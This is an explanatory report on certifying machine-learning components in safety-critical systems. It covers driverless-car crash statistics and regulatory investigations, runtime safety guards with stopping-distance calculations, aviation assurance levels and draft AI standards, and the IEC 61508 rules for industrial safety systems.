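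The specification in this example is incomplete because of what is on the road, so it would still be incomplete if engineers programmed the detector by hand. This is the best argument for machine learning. If neither method comes with a complete specification, engineers lose less assurance by choosing machine learning than they would if hand-written code could be fully specified, and they can choose whichever method makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

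Engineers still need something to test against. Spanfelner and colleagues propose measuring how often the system violates its safety goal under combinations of difficult conditions, and comparing this with an accepted rate. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) suggests treating the test data as the requirement. In its example, the specification requires test data with 40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights, and sets a required recognition rate for pedestrians and vehicles in each condition. A reviewer could easily see that this specification leaves out snow. The specification is still partial, because it doesn't define which rainy nights the test should include.

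### Hand-designed and learned detectors

Before deep learning, engineers designed the features that a detector used. The best-known pedestrian detector of this kind, published by Dalal and Triggs in 2005, divides part of an image into small cells and counts the edges in each direction within each cell. A classifier then uses these counts to label that part of the image as a person or not. An algorithm set the classifier's weights from examples, so even this detector was partly learned.

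On a standard benchmark of video filmed from a car, the 2005 detector missed about 68 per cent of pedestrians at the usual false-alarm settings. Ten years of better hand-designed features reduced this to about 18 per cent. By 2016, detectors that also learned their features missed about 10 per cent. Deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in general, from 26 per cent to less than 3 per cent, according to the National Academies.

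The rate at which a car misses pedestrians in individual images is a poor guide to how often it hits someone, because the car captures many successive images of the same person and may also have radar and lidar. Missing one pedestrian in ten would be intolerable if the car relied on a single image. Engineers need results from the road to measure how often the car hits people.

### What driverless cars achieve on the road

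The best evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver in parts of several US cities. Unlike most of its competitors, Waymo publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses this mileage to compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

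Robotaxi operators had to report any physical contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or test vehicles from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the crashes that met or might have met this test, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

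Waymo's own analysis uses a different method and covers more miles, but the reduction in injury crashes is almost the same:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

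Waymo's rates are higher in both rows because it counts every alleged injury and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers don't report. It also adjusts the human rate for where in each city its cars drive most. This makes a big difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's reduction there is 90 per cent by its own method and 76 per cent by theirs. For crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and no reduction in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

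None of the crashes in the 2021 to 2024 data was fatal, but that could easily be luck, since human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo's larger data set is more informative. It contains about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found slightly more cyclist crashes per mile than for human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes. Waymo has since recorded nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

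Some of the difference has little to do with how well the cars drive. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Both comparisons leave out motorways, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The results don't carry over to other companies. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

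The figures describe complete systems, which include lidar, radar, maps and remote staff as well as neural networks. They show that a car can be much safer than the average driver even though nobody has completely specified what it must recognise. The cars still fall well short of aviation standards. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 200 times the rate allowed for losing an airliner's flight controls. The comparison is harsh on the cars because the count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

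### How much of the driving to learn

Kuwajima and colleagues divide automated driving into perception, planning (choosing a path and speed) and control (turning the plan into steering and braking). They expect perception and planning to use learned models where needed, and control to remain conventional. Developers disagree most about whether to use learned models for planning.

| Design | Learned | Conventional | Use in late 2026 |
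|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception, programmed planning | Recognition of road users and lanes | Planning and control | Common in driver assistance, such as emergency braking |
| End-to-end | Everything from camera image to planned path | Mainly control | Tesla's Full Self-Driving, under driver supervision |
| Parallel stacks | One complete driving system | A second driving system and a switch between them | Announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as driver assistance |

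Programmed planning keeps the traffic rules in code that people can review. A rule such as "stop at a red light" passes Salay and Czarnecki's test once the car has detected that the light is red. But the traffic rules leave out much of driving, such as how to get past a delivery van while an oncoming driver hesitates. Programmers have to add a rule for each such situation, and the rules start to interfere with one another, as they did in TCAS.

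Tesla used hand-written code to plan the car's driving until version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which reached ordinary customers in early 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving in cities. This is the end-to-end learning that Salay and colleagues didn't want ISO 26262 to encourage. The network can learn habits of good drivers that no one has described, but a reviewer can no longer inspect the specific code that makes the car stop at red lights.

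Waymo is harder to classify. The company said in late 2025 that a large learned model interprets the scene and proposes paths, which a separate layer in the car checks. Waymo's record is therefore better evidence for combining learning with checking than for programmed planning.

Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz use both kinds of planner. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional driving stack (the software that turns sensor data into steering commands). An evaluator lets the network drive in situations it classifies as within the network's abilities, and otherwise switches to the conventional stack. Mercedes-Benz planned to offer the system in the United States in 2026, with the driver responsible for watching the road.

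The second stack helps most if the two systems fail in different situations. If both use the same learned perception and it misses a pedestrian, both will plan a path through that person. The evaluator also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is a perception problem too. A complete conventional stack is a large program, far harder to verify than the one-line heater cut-off.

### What regulators found in Tesla's system

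The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has several investigations into FSD. In October 2025 it opened one into traffic violations that covered 2.88 million vehicles, as Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported. NHTSA had 58 reports of cars running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light.

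Engineers could have programmed a rule against running red lights. Some owners complained that FSD had not recognised the signal correctly, and if they were right, a programmed planner would have made the same mistake. With separate perception and planning, engineers could check whether the car had detected a red light. In an end-to-end network, that information may not exist as a separate value they can look up.

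NHTSA is also investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, and its "degradation detection system" is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see properly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and such an upgrade typically comes before a recall.

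These crashes provide little evidence about end-to-end planning, because the fatal one happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached ordinary customers, and the alleged defect is in detecting poor visibility. Not every crash in a car with FSD counts against the software, either. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case where the driver had overridden it.

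FSD also has no crash rate that can be compared with Waymo's. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. A crash rate calculated from that mileage would still measure the software and a supervising driver together. Tesla has started to remove the driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency is examining how Tesla certified that the Cybercabs meet federal safety standards.

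### The Simplex architecture

When no driver can step in, a runtime guard has to do it. The best-known general design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify, as long as a simpler one can always rescue the system. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-tried control laws of the 747. For a car with a learned planner, it would work like this:

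1. Engineers choose a simple conventional controller that they can verify. In a car, it might brake to a stop in the current lane.
2. They calculate the recovery region, the set of states from which this controller can always keep the system safe. For the car, these are the combinations of speed and free distance that still leave room to stop.
3. In each cycle, the learned planner proposes a command.
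4. A monitor predicts the state at the next cycle if the car carries out that command.
5. If the predicted state is inside the recovery region, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

If the car starts inside the recovery region, it can always stop in time, because the monitor blocks any command that would take it outside. The proof doesn't depend on the planner, so Tesla or Waymo could retrain a planning network every week without repeating it. The proof holds only if the measured distance is accurate, the car brakes as well as assumed, and nothing else enters the free space.

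### A speed limit from measured distance

Suppose that a lidar measures the distance to the nearest solid object in the car's path. The guard subtracts 3 m for measurement error and a gap at standstill, which leaves a usable distance *s*. With a delay *t* before the brakes act and a guaranteed deceleration *a*, the stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *a* · (√(*t*² + 2*s*/*a*) − *t*)

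With a delay of 0.5 s and decelerations of 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one, the limits are:

| Measured distance | Highest speed, dry | Highest speed, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 141 km/h | 102 km/h |
| 60 m | 84 km/h | 61 km/h |
| 25 m, as in fog | 49 km/h | 36 km/h |

If the lidar detects no object, the guard uses the lidar's reliable detection range. Fog shortens this range, which lowers the speed limit even on an empty road.

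Now suppose the car is on a dry road at 23 m/s (83 km/h), with a stationary object 60 m ahead. It needs 55.6 m to stop and has 57 m, so it is inside the recovery region. The planner asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². One cycle of 0.1 s later, the car would be going 23.2 m/s and would have 54.7 m of usable distance, but it would need 56.5 m. The monitor rejects the command. Holding the speed steady would fail as well, so the guard brakes. The check is one line of code:

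`allow = distance_next - 3 >= t*v_next + v_next*v_next/(2*a)`

In traffic, this guard would be far too cautious. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it would keep about 90 m behind every car, as if the car ahead could stop dead. In 2017, researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes that the car ahead needs some distance to stop too. The minimum gap is

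*d* = *v*·*t* + ½·*g*·*t*² + (*v* + *g*·*t*)²/(2*a*) − *u*²/(2*b*)

Here *g* is the most the following car might accelerate during its delay, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, and *b* is the hardest that car could brake. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with *g* = 2 and *b* = 8 m/s², the gap is 39 m, a normal distance on a motorway. This gap is safe only if the car ahead never decelerates faster than *b*, but it could stop faster if it hit a stationary lorry.

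No setting of the guard prevents every collision. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 23 m to stop, so it will hit a child who runs out 10 m ahead. Engineers have to decide which surprises the car must allow for and limit its speed accordingly, for example beside parked cars. The car must again rely on perception to recognise places where a child might appear.

### A guard that depends on perception

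The lidar guard is independent of the neural network because lidar measures distance directly, from the time light takes to return. FSD has to estimate distances from camera images, and a guard that used these estimates would fail along with the planner. The heater cut-off had the same weakness when it relied on a learned temperature estimate.

The visibility crashes show how such a common failure can happen. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and did not warn the driver in time. NHTSA notes that Tesla dropped radar from mid-2021. The agency has since asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. Radar would make errors of its own, as with the drinks can, but glare would not affect it.

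In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how far away the system can detect an object in fog, smoke and glare, and separately how far away it can classify one. The safe speed for a car with a guard depends on which of these distances the guard relies on. Suppose a car can detect objects at 60 m but can only classify them at 25 m. If the guard brakes for everything the car detects, the car can drive at up to 84 km/h on a dry road and still stop in time. If the object must be classified before the guard brakes, the limit falls to 49 km/h.

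Uber's fatal crash in 2018 involved this dependence on classification. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

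A guard that monitored only the car's own lane would also have reacted too late. At about 70 km/h, with the braking assumed above, the car had to start braking roughly two seconds before the impact, when she was still in the next lane. A guard could have predicted her path from her sideways movement, using only a series of measured positions and without classifying her. But it would then have to brake for any object heading towards the car's lane, and many of those stop at the kerb.

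Stopping is not always enough either. In the Cruise accident, another vehicle had thrown the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Pulling over was its safe response to a minor collision. To choose the right response, the car had to detect that a person was underneath it.

### Braking when nothing is there

A guard that brakes for anything solid will sometimes brake for a plastic bag or water spray. If it checks the road ten times a second, even one false alarm per million checks would make it brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

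Engineers can make the system wait for several detections in a row before it brakes. On a dry road, waiting an extra 0.3 s lowers the highest speed from which the car can stop within 60 m only from 84 to 78 km/h. Waiting helps against random noise, but a manhole cover that looks like a car will probably still look like one three cycles later. Longer waits are dangerous. Uber's software held back for one second after it detected an emergency, because its developers were worried about false alarms, and that second used up most of the time left before the collision.

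Tesla's customers have reported many cases of needless braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars from 2021 and 2022 and about 25,900 incidents with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency found no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026. After software updates, reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the time it closed.

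That is more reassuring about brief slowing than about emergency stops. Suppose a driver follows 30 m behind at 30 m/s, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes as hard as the car ahead. If that car slows by 15 miles per hour (6.7 m/s), the gap shrinks by 10 m and the cars don't collide. If it brakes to a stop, the follower needs a gap of 45 m to avoid a collision and has only 30 m. Tesla's drivers also usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a Cybercab.

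Waymo has also improved least on rear-end collisions. Its cars have had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up about half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, but there were so few crashes that the difference could be due to chance. The pattern may be partly due to cautious braking, but it may also arise because a car has little control over the driver behind it.

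Engineers can reduce the danger by having the guard act early. If it lowers the speed limit as the visible distance shrinks, the car slows gently and seldom needs an emergency stop. Low speed also makes the remaining mistakes less harmful. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers a Tesla function that drives the car to its owner at low speed. Blocked cameras and parking gates also caused problems for this function, but the resulting property damage was minor.

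## Aircraft rules: learned components kept out of the most critical functions

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a car maker may use a learned component for any function, even emergency braking, if it can argue convincingly that the result is safe. In aviation, by contrast, EASA has said that it will at first accept no learned components in functions whose failure could bring down an airliner, however well the components do in tests. An international standard in preparation sets the same limit.

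### Levels A to D

For large airliners, the development assurance levels (DALs) work like this:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to fly accurately | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
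| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 26 |

DO-178C, the software standard that the American and European aviation authorities both accept, sets the objectives for each level. At level A, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. At level C, tests only have to run every statement, and level D has no coverage target. Level E is for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

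The level also depends on the aircraft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* explains that a function whose failure would be catastrophic requires level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many small aeroplanes. Limiting learned components to level C therefore doesn't keep them out of every function whose failure can kill people.

EASA also sorts AI systems into levels 1 to 3 by how much the human hands over to them, from advice to advanced automation. These levels are largely separate from levels A to D. A system that only advises the pilot can still be safety-critical if bad advice could cause a crash.

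### The ceiling and the unfinished standard

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA limited initial approvals to learned components that contain no level A or B items. It explained that there is little experience of applying its guidance in operation, and that nobody has yet established an acceptable way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA promised to revisit the limit once it has more experience.

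If two independent parts would both have to fail to cause an accident, developers may normally build each to a lower level than the whole. EASA's paper does not allow this inside a learned component, so a manufacturer could not combine two separately trained networks and develop each to a lower level. The paper suggests adding a runtime guard that can switch to a conventional backup. This can make up for gaps in the evidence about the training, but the manufacturer must still do the full safety assessment.

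EUROCAE is writing the standard jointly with the American engineering society SAE, so it has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a draft that covers only offline supervised learning, and only up to level C. If the safety assessment gives a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. For air traffic systems on the ground, which have their own software levels, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's concept paper.

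The standard did not appear in mid-2026 as planned. EUROCAE first aimed for the end of 2025. The committee then received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and moved the date to June 2026, and the annual report later gave the third quarter. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The final scope could therefore still change, but *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports no agreement even on initial guidance for levels A and B. The committee plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), in a second issue.

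EASA's rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aerospace Innovations reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning (learning from data without correct answers attached) in systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

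EASA has drafted a new version of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human needs to be present (EASA, 2026). According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would let a manufacturer reduce the required level by one if its AI demonstrably made flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures.

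The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with applications, while EASA starts with standards, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace. The FAA settles new questions project by project, beginning with functions at low levels such as D. It will first approve models that do not learn once in service.

### Three billion hours

For the most critical functions, testing alone cannot provide enough evidence. Suppose a system fails at random, on average *λ* times per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *λ*, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

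e^(−*λT*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *T* is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

| Level | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |

Even these figures are optimistic. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for level A to 4.7 billion hours. If engineers fix the fault or retrain the network, they have a new system and must restart the test. The test conditions must also resemble real operation, including its rare situations. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are about 14 million hours at 20 miles per hour, less than half a per cent of the three billion hours.

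EASA's ceiling is close to where testing stops being practical, although EASA does not justify it with this calculation. A large company could run enough tests for level C, and perhaps for level B if the software stayed unchanged for years, but not for level A.

The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the statistical argument in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They were writing about software in general, which then meant code written by people. They also considered running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then fail together only once in ten billion hours. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, which nobody can show without the same impossible amount of testing. Two neural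 networks trained on the same data would be even less likely to fail independently.

### Why conventional software escapes the demand

Airliners run Level A software even though nobody has tested it for three billion hours. Authorities instead accept evidence that its developers followed DO-178C, such as traceability, independent reviews and tests that exercise every condition.

Critics can reasonably call this a double standard. No calculation shows that meeting 71 objectives produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The acceptable failure rate for level A is a hundred times lower than for level B, but level A has only two more objectives, although it also requires stricter coverage and more independent checking. The objectives also do little to catch wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, conventional software did what its specification required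 but pushed the nose down repeatedly because it relied on a single faulty sensor.

There are also good reasons to treat the two kinds of software differently. Testing conventional code on one input gives good evidence about similar inputs, as with the heater cut-off, but testing a large network does not. Airliners have depended on conventional software for flight control since the 1980s, and investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to a coding error. That record doesn't prove a rate of 10⁻⁹ for any single program, but learned components have no comparable record.

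EASA asks for evidence that can replace traceability and code review, and says that some of this evidence is not yet available for the highest levels. It does not demand three billion hours from networks, which would be unfair without demanding the same from code. The missing evidence is a sound reason for the ceiling to exclude a large network that interprets images. The ceiling also excludes small networks whose every possible input engineers could check, such as a collision-avoidance network that receives only rounded inputs, though the missing evidence is a weaker reason to exclude them.

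### A cruise-altitude adviser at level D

The best cruising altitude for an airliner depends on its weight, the temperature and the wind, and it rises as the aircraft burns fuel. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins trained a compact neural network to take its place as a surrogate regression model.

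Collins chose the function because a failure would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is only level D, and a bad suggestion would mainly waste fuel. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the network offered no new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that the effort took more than a year of direct work with the FAA.

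Collins first sent the FAA a white paper that described the network, its operating domain, the data, the training procedure and the test results. They then agreed on what would count as proof of compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper, its usual document for questions that the existing rules don't answer. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. It covers the method of showing compliance and does not by itself approve installing the network in an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network was only one part of a larger program, but that the FAA did not relax any requirements for that reason.

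In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics that show whether a trained model reliably meets its requirements. The last column applies them to a cruise-altitude adviser.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example of a question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with those in the data | Does the network reproduce the algorithm's altitudes? |
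| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operating domain, and those outside it | What does it suggest if the pilot enters an impossible weight? |
| Expected error | The statistical error on new predictions | How far off will it be on flights that are not in the data? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | How certain is that error figure? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Can one degree of temperature move the suggestion by 4,000 feet? |
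| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do they include heavy aircraft in hot air? |

The FAA expects applicants to turn each characteristic into a requirement and to show that the deployed system meets it. The list does not include an error bound. Engineers could derive one as they did for the stopping-distance network, if the data cover the domain closely and the engineers know how fast the outputs of the algorithm and the network can change.

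Collins used machine learning to calculate the altitude with less computation, although a conventional algorithm could already calculate it. Under Salay and Czarnecki's rule, Collins would first have had to show that no conventional shortcut, such as a table, was good enough. The project is also a limited precedent, because level D requirements are light and most learned components have no trusted algorithm to compare with.

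### A helicopter weight estimator at level C

Airbus Helicopters is working on a harder regression problem, estimating a helicopter's weight in flight. Helicopters have no sensor to measure it, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel, passengers and cargo, using deliberately pessimistic figures. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings, because a heavy helicopter climbs less well, and would help predict when parts will wear out.

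In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. They assume the function is level C, the highest level the draft standard covers. The network's inputs are 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The network is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, both forwards and backwards, and carries some information from each step to the next.

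Valot and colleagues see no obvious formula that links these 350 numbers to the weight, so they specify the network's accuracy statistically. One measure is the average error as a share of the maximum take-off weight. The other is *R*², which compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the average weight *ȳ*:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²

Here *yᵢ* is the true weight and *ŷᵢ* is the estimate. The team tested the network on 2,110 take-offs not used in training.

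| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| *R*² | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error, at 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| *R*², at 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes, the average error would be 190 kg. An *R*² of 84.9 per cent means that the root-mean-square error is about 39 per cent of the error from always guessing the mean.

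Much of the work went into making the network run on the aircraft's computer exactly as it did in training. The team replaced the network's usual curved functions with simple limits, which are faster to calculate and keep every intermediate value within a known range. They used a formal method to prove that no value could exceed the range its data type can store. They also required the installed network to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one, and it did in eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which changed the rounding.

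The team stores the network's parameters in a separate data file with a checksum, so Airbus can retrain the network without changing the certified code. Simple rules reject inputs outside the operating domain.

All this shows that the installed network is a faithful copy of a model with a small average error. But a small average error doesn't limit how wrong a single estimate can be, as with the heater's learned temperature estimate.

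The test set is also small for level C. Even if none of the 2,110 estimates had been dangerously wrong, the earlier calculation would only show that such errors happen less than once in about 700 take-offs. At one take-off per hour, the engineers would need about 300,000 take-offs without a dangerous error to match the rate for a major failure.

The direction of the error also matters, as with stopping distance. The pessimistic sum is meant to overestimate the weight, but the requirements treat overestimates and underestimates alike. If a terrain warning system uses a weight that is too low, it may warn too late. The design also limits the estimate to between the empty weight and the maximum take-off weight, so the estimator can never report that the helicopter is overloaded. It would therefore be safer to use the network alongside the crew's weight calculation than in place of it.

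Conventional alternatives exist. The earlier work that Valot and colleagues cite includes a 2009 method for estimating weight in flight and a 2016 feasibility study of optical fibre sensors that measure weight and balance. Physics also gives a direct relation for an ideal rotor in a steady hover. If *P* is the power that the rotor uses, *ρ* the density of the air and *A* the area that the rotor sweeps, the weight *W* (as a force) is

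*W* = (2*ρA* · *P*²)^(1/3)

An error of 3 per cent in the power causes an error of only 2 per cent in the weight. Real rotors use more power than this, and wind and closeness to the ground affect the result, so engineers would have to fit correction factors to flight data. They would still have a formula with a few constants that they can check. The network's advantage is that it works during an ordinary take-off, without a steady hover. To justify the network under Salay and Czarnecki's rule, Airbus would have to show that a fitted formula is not accurate enough.

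### Behaviour or technique

Ford thinks authorities should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, not by its "implementation choice". He thinks pilots don't care whether a function uses a neural network or conventional code, as long as it works and warns them when it fails. Ford's company sells learned components, so he has a commercial interest in this position.

The FAA partly agrees. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has criticised the draft standard for focusing on the development process rather than the system that ends up in the aircraft. Its six characteristics all describe a model's data or outputs, and engineers could measure most of them for a lookup table too.

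The draft standard, by contrast, restricts learned components by technique. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limits on level and type of learning as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The helicopter estimator's design includes a second learned model that could make the estimator safer by detecting unfamiliar flight data. The draft doesn't cover this model because it uses unsupervised learning.

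Ford's principle works well for the cruise-altitude adviser, because engineers can compare the network with the original algorithm as often as they like. At level A, relying on observed behaviour alone would require the three billion hours of testing. Authorities can approve even conventional software at that level only because they also examine how people specified, wrote and reviewed it. How a component was developed therefore matters, because it determines how much a limited number of tests can reveal about untested inputs.

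Whether a component is learned is still a crude guide to how strong the evidence for it is. For the 15-unit stopping-distance network, engineers can find the exact largest error. That is better evidence than exists for many conventional programs, yet the same ceiling would apply to this network as to one with millions of parameters. EASA's concept paper already has separate objectives for surrogate models, so EASA could raise the ceiling for them first, on the condition that the evidence covers every permitted input. This would admit small networks with a proved error bound and still exclude large ones that engineers can test only on a sample of inputs.

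That change would not help with perception, where aircraft makers most need machine learning. Joby Aviation is developing air taxis and a system meant to fly them automatically. Joby engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told the same panel that the system uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional methods for everything else. Evans reports that in a demonstration the aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on the taxiway. Durand wants each learned function surrounded by conventional layers that detect a failure, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode.

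A pilot on board may see an obstacle that the network misses. Without a pilot, the same miss can be catastrophic, and the required level may rise to A or B. The aircraft maker would then have to either use a conventional detector, such as radar, that can meet the safety requirement on its own, or wait until authorities accept evidence for learned components at those levels.

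## Industrial plants and infrastructure: established technology first, no language models for safety decisions

Factories, refineries and power stations have no equivalent of aviation's limit at level C. AI appears in a single line of the software tables in IEC 61508, their general standard for safety electronics. Newer documents from standards committees and security agencies go much further, but most are unfinished or voluntary.

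### One line in a table

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a trip circuit, which shuts a process down when a measurement passes a limit. On the standard's SIL scale, a SIL 1 function that rarely has to act may fail at most one in ten times it is needed. Each higher level allows a tenth as many failures, so SIL 4 allows at most one in 10,000.

The current software part is the second edition (IEC, 2010). Its tables grade techniques for each SIL. One software architecture technique is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A team may still use it at those levels if it can justify the choice to the safety assessor.

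The entry concerns AI that deals with faults while a safety system is running. Suppose a trip circuit has three pressure sensors and one starts to give odd readings. A conventional design might count the odd sensor as a vote to shut down. With AI-based fault correction, a program would estimate the correct reading and continue with that value, which could hide a real rise in pressure if the estimate is wrong.

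The entry on AI does not cover a camera that detects people near a robot, because the camera is not correcting a fault. It also does not cover AI in the ordinary control system, outside the safety system, or AI tools that help engineers write software. But the rest of the standard still applies to a learned component in a safety system. These general requirements are a bigger obstacle for a neural network than the entry on AI, because much of the standard assumes code that people can read. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

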